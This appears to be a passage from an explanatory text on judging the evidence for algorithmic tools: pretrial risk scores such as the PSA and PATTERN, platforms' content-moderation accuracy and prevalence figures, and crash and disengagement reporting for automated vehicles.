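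This comparison works only if the judges get similar cases, so it fails if the lenient judges handle more shoplifters. It also can't show what would happen if any of the 100 people whom even the lenient judges detained were released, which is what a county that wants to empty its jail most needs to know.

Bounds like the 16% to 76% above require no assumption about the judges, but they can be too wide to be useful. They narrow when the court releases more people, or when the tool and the judges mostly agree.

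### What a simulated gain leaves out

The best-known estimate of what such tools could achieve comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on New York City bail records. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports their finding that following the algorithm's rankings could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Racial disparities would also fall. In the main simulation, "crime" meant missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only flight risk.

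Kleinberg and colleagues warned that such a comparison can be distorted by *omitted payoffs*, which are things that judges may care about but the simulation doesn't count. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old with a 40% risk of rearrest and detains a 45-year-old with a 30% risk. An algorithm that minimises rearrests would reverse the two decisions, and the simulation would record 0.1 fewer expected rearrests. But if the judge thinks that jail does more damage to teenagers, or that teenagers are less to blame, the original decision wasn't a prediction error.

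The researchers checked other outcomes in their data, including violent crime and racial disparities, but they couldn't check aims that nobody records. Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly, and their own study of Virginia gives some evidence for this.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the effects using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Kentucky's tool predated the PSA. The same law also changed drug penalties, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the tool's effect. The study does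 show that requiring judges to consider a score may have little lasting effect on pretrial detention.

Virginia used risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies, aiming to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative avoided incarceration.

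Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing changes among eligible and ineligible defendants over the same period. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, so judges had shifted prison time from low scorers to high scorers. If the scores had improved judges' choices, recidivism should have fallen, but the study found no robust evidence that it did. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reaches the same conclusion. This design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can fully verify.

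Age seems to explain part of the result. Young defendants got high risk scores because they reoffend more, but judges often spared them incarceration anyway. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. Incarceration lowered recidivism for up to seven years after sentencing, so the data didn't support another possible explanation, that prison cancelled out the benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend.

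Stevenson and Doleac also built their own tool to see whether a better one would have helped. Even under ideal conditions, its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in recidivism. The scores still separated many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, so a ranking can be useful on average but very uncertain for any one person.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court official, called a commissioner, could see the PSA and its recommendation in only half of all first hearings after an arrest. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

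The PSA affected decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. But 28% of all cases with the PSA led to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of cases without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The PSA did no detectable harm, but the county had hoped it would improve at least some of these outcomes.

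The trial could have missed a small benefit. An interim analysis used 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. At that size, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 percentage points less new criminal activity to 3.6 points more. This rules out a reduction close to a quarter in this county, but not a fall from 27% to 26%.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, carried out that interim analysis to find out whether the PSA reduced mistaken decisions. A mistake here means giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, or requiring cash bail from someone who wouldn't have offended with a signature bond. Selective labels hide the second kind of mistake, but randomisation gets round the problem. For each group of 1,000 cases, let b be the number given cash bail, r the number given a signature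 bond who then offend, and p the number who would offend if everyone got a signature bond. Then

wrongly given a signature bond = r

wrongly given cash bail = b − (p − r)

total mistakes = b + 2r − p

Nobody knows p, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. For example, if the PSA led to 10 more people getting cash bail and 5 fewer offences by people with signature bonds, the total number of mistakes wouldn't change. The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the decision, which would be false if a commissioner told someone their score and knowing it changed how they behaved.

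Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions when officials could see the Public Safety Assessment. Officials agreed with it in 75% of cases when they could see it and 70% when they couldn't, but they imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups.

The analysis also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA's recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the officials' decisions did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the officials. Whether releasing fewer people who go on to offend could justify the extra bail depends on how the two errors are weighted, as it did for harm-weighted patrols. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried counting an unnecessary bail decision as anything from a hundredth to a hundred times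 as bad as a wrong release. They found no weight in that range at which the data showed the PSA to be better than the officials, though at some weights the results were inconclusive.

Results from one court may not carry over to another, because judges in one county may ignore a tool's scores while judges in another defer to them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County records to simulate judges with different biases and study how those biases changed the estimated effect.

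### A second trial, in Utah

Utah's judges were much harsher to begin with. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a randomised trial in four counties there, with 9,855 first arrests. The judges made the initial decision from paper files, without a hearing. They released 18% of people without cash bail when they couldn't see the PSA, and 24% when they could.

So the PSA made Utah's judges more lenient, although they still required cash bail from most of the people it recommended releasing. Its effect on crime looks small. The paper gives rates of new criminal activity for each combination of decision and recommendation, and they average to about 16% of cases without the PSA and 17% with it over two years. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size with this many cases. A court that wanted to use cash bail less might reasonably count this as a success, even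 though the PSA did not reduce crime.

### Are developers responsible for what judges do?

A developer can reply that a risk tool should be judged only on its predictions, just as a thermometer isn't faulty because a doctor prescribed the wrong drug. Reports from the PSA's supporters fit this view. Advancing Pretrial, for instance, summarises a study of Fulton County, Georgia, as showing that higher scores go with more missed court dates and rearrests.

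The reply is somewhat convincing for Virginia, where judges often had the prediction and chose leniency for other reasons. It is less convincing for Dane County, where the predictions themselves seem to have been weak. Griffin and colleagues found that the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The developer could object that this finding covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the scores would look less informative than they were.

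But even perfect predictions might not have helped much. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people in Dane County would misbehave with a signature bond but not with low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whichever they got. Among people who scored 5, seeing the PSA moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, the change would prevent

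13 × 0.05 = 0.65

cases of misbehaviour per 100 people. Griffin and colleagues call both explanations, weak predictions and ineffective bail, their best guesses.

Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types. Some will stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some will be arrested either way. For others, bail prevents an arrest, and for the rest it causes one, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know which defendants bail would stop. A risk score estimates the chance of an arrest without bail, so it gives those defendants the same high number as people who would be arrested either way.

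The developer's reply therefore defends only a claim about accuracy. A company that sells only predictions can fairly ask to be judged on its predictions. If it also promises less crime or fewer people in jail, it needs evidence from courts where judges used the tool. The PSA also comes with a formula for recommending what the judge should do, so its makers can't treat the decision as solely the judge's responsibility.

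### PATTERN's annual check

The First Step Act requires the US Justice Department to review PATTERN, validate it and publish the results every year, which is more than most buyers of risk tools get. An early review found discrepancies in some of the measures used to build PATTERN, and the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how consultants and Bureau of Prisons staff worked on these discrepancies.

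The reviewers aren't fully independent. The National Institute of Justice is the Justice Department's research agency, and the Bureau of Prisons, which uses PATTERN, belongs to the same department. The 2021 review was part of the contract under which consultants had developed the tool. By the third and fourth reports, the National Institute of Justice had hired two other researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque. They didn't build PATTERN, but the department still pays them.

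The reviews also examine a narrow set of questions. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) tested predictive strength, racial and ethnic neutrality, and "dynamic validity", meaning whether changes in a prisoner's score correspond to changes in their risk. These are sensible tests of a prediction. Selective labels are also less of a problem than at a bail hearing, because most federal prisoners are eventually released and their outcomes can be recorded.

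None of these tests shows whether using PATTERN has reduced recidivism, which was the main goal of the Act's prison reforms. PATTERN could keep an AUC of 0.78 for ten years even if the programmes it steers people into don't reduce recidivism at all. Prisoners in the two lowest risk levels can use credits earned in programmes to leave prison earlier, and those in the two highest levels generally can't. The department could therefore compare people just on either side of that cutoff, as researchers did with Wisconsin's school scores. This would show how the risk label affects later arrests without randomising anyone.

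### What a buyer should ask to see

The vendor should define the outcome, including whether an arrest without a conviction counts and how time spent in jail is counted. A buyer can then ask for a table with one row for each score, giving the number of people released, the number detained and the number with each outcome. Validation reports often give rates only for people who were released. If the number detained is included, the buyer can also calculate bounds on the rate for everyone with a given score.

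The study should cover the buyer's own county or one much like it, and its funding matters. In *Public safety assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) tested the PSA in Kentucky with money from the foundation that had supported the tool's development. A buyer should still consider this study, but should also want one with different funding.

A claim about a tool's effect on crime or jail populations should rest on a comparison between cases with the tool and similar cases without it. The results should include an uncertainty interval, so that readers don't mistake "no significant difference" for proof of no effect. They should also cover days in jail and effects by age and race, since these are among the aims that a prediction of rearrest leaves out. A court that plans to respond to high scores with bail, supervision or text-message reminders should ask for evidence that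 the response works, because the scores don't show whether it does.

Dane County's randomised trial took about six and a half years from its start to the final report. Few buyers will wait that long, but they can find out much sooner whether judges are deciding differently, because courts record each decision the day it is made. If judges make almost the same decisions with and without the score over a few months of randomised hearings, the tool is unlikely to be changing how many people commit crimes.

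## Judging content moderation figures

Social media companies can check their moderation decisions more easily than a court can check its decision to keep someone in jail, since the court can't learn whether that person would have reoffended. The companies can keep copies of the posts they remove, they still host the ones they leave up, and they can pay people to review a sample of both. But most of the moderation figures they publish only count what their software, staff and users did.

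Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls counts such as the numbers of removals, user reports and appeals *operational metrics*. *Evaluation metrics* add a human judgement of whether the platform's decisions were right under its own rules. They include precision, recall and *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Davy compares operational metrics to police crime figures, which leave out unreported crimes. A platform can fill that gap by examining its own content, whereas criminologists have to survey victims.

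### Proactive rate

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) explains a figure that the company publishes for Facebook and Instagram:

proactive rate = content acted on before any user reported it / all content acted on

Suppose people write 1,000 hateful posts. Software removes 48 of them, and moderators remove another 2 after users report them. The proactive rate is 48/50, or 96%. Recall is 50/1,000, or 5%. The 950 posts that stay up don't affect the proactive rate, which would still be 96% if the 50 removed posts had been the only hateful ones.

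The rate can rise as moderation gets worse. If users give up on reporting, the two reported posts stay up and the rate rises to 48/48, or 100%. If the software instead also removes 150 harmless posts, the rate becomes 198/200, or 99%.

Meta uses the rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, but acknowledges several of these problems. It warns that the rate omits violations Meta never detected, and doesn't reflect how long a post stayed up or how many people saw it in that time. If spammers shared 10 million posts with the same malicious link and the software recognised the link, the rate would jump without any improvement in detection. The rate might also fall because users had got better at reporting.

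The proactive rate shows how little a platform's removals depend on user reports. That helps a platform plan how many people to employ to read reports, but a parent or regulator can't use it to work out how much rule-breaking content is left. Platforms still publicise the rate. In its first report under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, TikTok said that it removed 96.3% of the rule-breaking content it took down before any user had reported it, according to Social Media Today.

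### Two figures for Facebook in 2021

In 2021 Facebook was reporting a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech. Then a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents that put the share of hate the company acted on at 3% to 5%, and the share of violence and incitement at 0.6%, according to The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021). The two hate speech figures can both be true, like the 96% and 5% in the example above.

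In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, replied that critics were wrong to focus on removals. When Facebook's software suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to remove it, it may show the post to fewer people. A lower threshold for removal would catch more hate speech, but would also delete posts by people describing or condemning it. Rosen agreed that the proactive rate, which had risen from 23.6%, doesn't show what the company misses. He said people should watch prevalence instead, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 views per 10,000.

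Rosen was right that recall for removals leaves out part of the work. A hateful post that three people see probably does less damage than one that reaches a million. But Rosen didn't offer another estimate of the share that Facebook removed, and the leaked estimate suggests that removals did little to bring prevalence down. Suppose the 5% means that removals prevented 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had. Without any removals, prevalence would have been

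5 / 0.95 = 5.26 views per 10,000

So removals prevented about a quarter of a view per 10,000, while prevalence fell by nearly five. Most of the fall must have had other causes, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, or changes in what people posted or how reviewers labelled it. Rosen credits improved AI with a significant part of the fall but doesn't break the fall down by cause. The calculation also depends on an assumption about whether the leaked percentages refer to posts or views, which The Next Web's article doesn't specify.

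### Sampling views

To estimate prevalence, a platform draws a random sample of views, has reviewers label what each viewer saw, and divides the number of violations by the sample size. Prevalence is much better evidence than the proactive rate because the sample can include posts that no software flagged and no user reported.

The samples have to be large because violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about 5 hateful ones on average, but could easily contain 2 or 9 by chance. With 100,000 views, the expected number is 50 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.036% to 0.064%. That is enough to detect a fall by half but not by a tenth. If one language accounts for 1% of those views, the sample includes 1,000 views in that language, and most such samples would contain no hate speech in it.

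Small labelling errors can also distort prevalence estimates. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 2,000 as hateful, they will report a prevalence of 0.05% on a platform with no hate speech. If they miss half of the real cases, they will halve the estimate.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded a rise in the prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Users may therefore have seen about as much of this content as in the previous quarter. A change in labelling could also cause a fall in reported prevalence.

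In 2021 Rosen pointed out that Facebook had committed to an audit of its metrics by the accounting firm EY. If auditors only recalculate prevalence from the company's labels, they will miss this problem, just as ShotSpotter's auditors could not find errors that customers hadn't reported. Outside reviewers would need to label some of the same views themselves, without seeing the company's labels.

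Prevalence is an average, so even with perfect labels it doesn't show how exposure is distributed. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a billion views include 500,000 views of hate speech, which might be spread thinly over all users or concentrated on a few targets. Prevalence also falls if people watch more cooking videos and as much hate speech as before.

### TikTok's 97.6% and Meta's 90%

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Social Media Today reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If these percentages apply to the same 112 million items, the number of wrong removals is

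112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

or nearly 14,000 a day. The denominators may not match, however. According to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, the 112 million includes comments for the first time, along with videos, live streams, ads and product listings. The accuracy checks may not have covered all of them.

It also matters how TikTok confirmed that the decisions were correct. Global Dating Insights mentions "subsequent checks", which could mean that trained staff reviewed a random sample, or only that few users had won an appeal. TikTok has used appeals before, in its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, which defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that TikTok did not reinstate, about 94%. For the last quarter of 2023, TikTok defined accuracy as the share of videos and ads for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained", and reported accuracy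 rose to 98.6%.

The second definition seems to count a removal as accurate if nobody appeals it. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 videos, users appeal 230 of the removals, and TikTok reinstates 14 videos. The first definition gives 216/230, or 94%, and the second gives 986/1,000, or 98.6%. The change of definition alone could explain the whole improvement. TikTok also included more kinds of automated action in the later figure, so outsiders can't tell whether its software got better.

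The newer figures are no easier to compare. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year, when the company removed about 27.8 million items. Six months later, accuracy fell to 97.6% on four times as many removals, but the drop may only reflect a change in what TikTok counted. If the 97.6% still depends on appeals, the implied 2.5 million wrongful removals is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it leaves out those that users didn't appeal.

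TikTok's worldwide figures give another reason for caution. In the third quarter of 2025 it removed 204.5 million videos and reinstated 8.95 million after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. That reinstatement rate of 4.4% is well above the 2.4% error rate for automated decisions in the EU. The two rates cover different sets of decisions, since the worldwide one is limited to videos and includes removals by human moderators. Both count only mistakes that somebody noticed.

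Meta first published its *enforcement precision*, the share of removals that were correct, in December 2025. For the third quarter of that year, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were mistakes. Meta also reported less than one mistaken removal per 1,000 pieces of content produced. Precision matters more to someone whose post was removed, because the second figure divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta left alone.

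These figures don't show that Meta is more careless than TikTok, because a company that looks harder for its mistakes will report more of them, and nobody outside has applied the same check to both. A company can also easily raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, which leaves more of the others up. Meta announced steps in January 2025 to allow more speech, and it associates the fall in mistakes with more targeted use of automation. A fair test of such a change measures precision and prevalence together. Meta says prevalence stayed steady in most areas, apart from increases it attributes mainly to labelling.

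### What appeals can show

Appeals can reveal a problem that isn't visible in removal counts. Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were wrong. Appeals can't show how many were wrong, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others.

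Users win many of the appeals they do make. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* covers its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's reviewers judge whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account, but the platform can reject their decisions.

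The Centre disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases it could review, or 59%. In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Those rulings don't show whether the platform was right. Its error rate across all decided cases could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if it was right in all 7,378 default cases, to 88%, if it was wrong in all of them.

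The 59% also depends heavily on who brings the disputes. Nearly half of the reviewed cases were about posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these. Without them, the overall figure falls to 48%. Three civil society groups that campaign on hate speech and related issues submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and they had good reason to choose posts that clearly broke the rules. The Centre can also often open a link to a post that is still up, but it needs the platform's help to see a removed one. Of the disputes it decided, it reviewed about two thirds of those about posts left up, but only a third of those about removed posts.

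A platform can make few mistakes and still lose a large share of disputes. Suppose it removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 2% of the wronged users dispute the decision, and 0.1% of the others do, the appeals body receives 100 valid disputes and 95 invalid ones. It rules against the platform 51% of the time, although only 5% of the removals were wrong.

The Centre's 59% can't be the error rate of all moderation decisions, because people choose which decisions to dispute. TikTok's 97.6% can't give that rate either, even if TikTok checked a perfect random sample, because it covers only automated enforcement and excludes the posts that TikTok wrongly left alone.

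### A sample that would give the error rate

An evaluator would need two random samples, one of removed posts and one of posts left up. Reviewers who don't work for the platform would judge each post under the rules that applied at the time, without knowing what the platform had decided. The first sample gives precision. If it contained 10,000 removals and 240 were wrong, precision would be 97.6%, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

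The second sample gives the rate of missed violations, and multiplying that rate by the number of posts left up gives the total missed. That total and the number of correct removals from the first sample are enough to calculate recall. The second sample must be much larger, for the same reason as with prevalence. Combining the two results into a single error rate would make any platform look almost perfect, as accuracy did for the burglar alarm.

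Reviewers will also disagree about some posts. In 2019, outside experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall, and said that reversals on appeal shouldn't be the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook answered that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although Davy points out that it was already using them internally. Ambiguity is a difficulty, but an evaluator can have two people judge each post separately and publish how often they agree. If they agree on 92% of posts, a difference between 97% and 98% means little.

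### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires them to publish regular transparency reports, and to send a public database a *statement of reasons* for each decision to restrict content or an account. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. (The Act also provides for audits and for access to data by researchers.)

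Most of the information required in the reports is operational, such as the numbers of notices, removals, complaints and reversals. Davy traces this to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The final requirements closely resemble the list in the consultation's questionnaire.

The exception is a duty to give "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with separate entries for accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must explain and justify their indicators, but the instructions don't give a formula for any of them.

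The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the results for eight of them. These are some of the figures the platforms gave:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
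| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

In YouTube's first row, the three percentages are consistent only if about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules. Out of 100,000 posts, about 1,080 would be violations, and the software would have caught about two of them. YouTube's automated moderation is probably not that weak, and the company may have counted only a narrow kind of automated decision.

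TikTok's recall is odd in another way, because 93.8% is also the share of removals that it automated. The other two figures suggest that this is not a coincidence. Suppose there are 1,000 rule-breaking posts. With a recall of 93.8%, the software removes 938 and misses 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it also removes about 23 harmless posts. If the test consisted of only those 1,023 posts, accuracy would be

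938 / 1,023 = 91.7%

TikTok reported 91.8%, and rounding can explain the difference. The calculation therefore seems to include almost no harmless posts that the software correctly left up, although most uploads are harmless. TikTok probably calculated recall as the share of removed posts that software removed without human help. If so, a post that both the software and the moderators missed doesn't lower the recall figure, just as it doesn't lower the proactive rate.

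Facebook's recall of 52% may be the more informative number, although it looks far worse. Software that misses half of all violations can still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but only if fewer than about 1% of the posts in the test broke the rules, as one would expect of ordinary posts. A regulator who ranked the platforms by recall might penalise the one that had checked for violations its software had missed.

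Trujillo and colleagues found that even simple counts differed between the platforms' reports and the database. Both should show the same number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. Facebook's numbers were close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million for user content, but the database had 170,000. X reported 21 million and had none in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements of reasons as fully automated.

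The law also requires accuracy figures for each official EU language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, Pinterest gave neither, and X covered only seven of the 24 languages. These gaps make it harder to find weak spots in smaller languages. digiQ, a Slovak group, took many posts to Appeals Centre Europe, mostly hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Because digiQ chose the posts, 84% isn't the error rate for Slovak, but it is a good reason to ask for that rate.

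### Rules and harm

Precision, recall and prevalence all measure moderation against rules that the platform writes. The Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal. If a platform drops its rule against a kind of insult, those insults no longer count as violations, so its prevalence figure can fall immediately even though users still see the same posts.

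A platform could enforce its rules perfectly and still leave people worse off. For example, its rules might allow a hundred classmates to send a girl one unkind message each. Prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content, gives a view of a slur the same weight whether the viewer is its target or an indifferent stranger. To find out whether moderation protects people, an evaluator could ask a random sample of users what abuse they have received and whether they stopped posting because of it, then compare their answers with those of similar users under a different moderation policy.

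## Judging automated vehicle safety figures

A car crash is easier to identify than a hateful post, and it usually leaves damage that somebody else can inspect. But the same fleet can look safe or dangerous depending on what counts as an event, who records it and how many miles the cars drove. Unlike the research software whose reward functions Knox and colleagues found so tolerant of crashes, these cars drive on public roads, so their outcomes can be counted.

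### Disengagements

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report their *disengagements* every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety.

Companies divided their test miles by the number of disengagements and advertised the result. Automotive Fleet quotes Google's claim that it had gone from 785 miles per disengagement of one type in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later. Drive.ai reported an improvement from 3 miles to 110, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Look What's Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out*. The 110 was for a single month, and Drive.ai had 151 disengagements in 6,572 miles altogether, or one every 44 miles.

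Miles per disengagement, the average distance between driver takeovers, gets worse when test drivers are careful. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles, and each company's software makes 20 dangerous mistakes. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. They take over 100 times, catch all 20 mistakes and have no crashes. The second company's drivers wait longer, so they take over only 25 times, catch 18 mistakes and crash twice. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 4,000.

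The company also decided whether safety had required a takeover. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for changing the rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The regulation's wording is narrower, so two honest companies could have counted differently. They could also have tested on very different roads. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports weren't designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out simulations, testing in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which a commercial robotaxi service needs.

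California dropped the requirement to report disengagements on April 28, 2026, when it adopted the rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV concluded that disengagements hadn't given meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report miles driven, crashes, hard braking, system failures that made a test driver take over, and *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it.

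Reporting immobilizations is an improvement because a stuck car can affect people even when no one crashes. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV had previously learned of immobilizations only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The system-failure count is less of a change because a company must still judge whether its own system failed.

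### Crash reports under the federal order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For cars that can do all the driving themselves, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away, and companies must report lesser crashes monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000.

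The monthly reports don't cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash that leaves a $1,500 dent in a robotaxi therefore enters the federal data, but one that leaves the same dent in a privately owned car on Autopilot doesn't.

The $1,000 threshold dates only from June 2025. Before that, a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A company's crash count could therefore have fallen after the amendment even if its cars drove as before.

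Some manufacturers know about more of their crashes than others. A robotaxi company has sensor records from its own fleet. A manufacturer that gets little remote data from its customers' cars may hear about a crash only if the owner mentions it, and the owner may not say that the automation was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes because it has better data. Tesla submits most of the driver-assistance reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes to its large fleet more than to a higher risk per mile.

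The biggest gap is in exposure data, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The California Assembly's paper counts 927 automated-vehicle crashes reported in the previous 12 months, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is a lot.

Dividing incidents by miles driven helps only if both figures cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that raw incident counts were roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. As the paper acknowledges, the incidents came from several places but the miles came only from California. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem of missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. But if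 a fleet halved every type of crash, its mix would stay the same, so this method can't show how safe a fleet is.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's permits amid claims that the company had shown officials its video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor internet connections and staff who relied on the video instead of describing the dragging, and did not find a plan to deceive. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

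A tally would have shown one crash and one badly injured pedestrian with or without the omitted detail, but the omission changed what readers could learn from the crash about the software. In the short version, another driver caused the collision and the automated car stopped. The omitted detail was that the car made the pedestrian's injuries worse after it had stopped. In the federal data, that kind of detail appears only in the narrative, one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

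### Waymo's comparison, step by step

Waymo publishes much more than the order requires. Waymo (2026) announced an update in September that covers 271.3 million miles driven through June with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The calculation starts with Waymo's federal crash reports. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, but only if another vehicle, person or object touched its car and the car wasn't parked. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it hit each other, that crash doesn't count. This rule matches police data, which don't list vehicles that made no contact, but it leaves out some harm that a robotaxi could cause.

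The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes, because when two cars collide, both drivers have had a crash. The national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites, counts each collision once, so it would be too low a benchmark for one company's cars.

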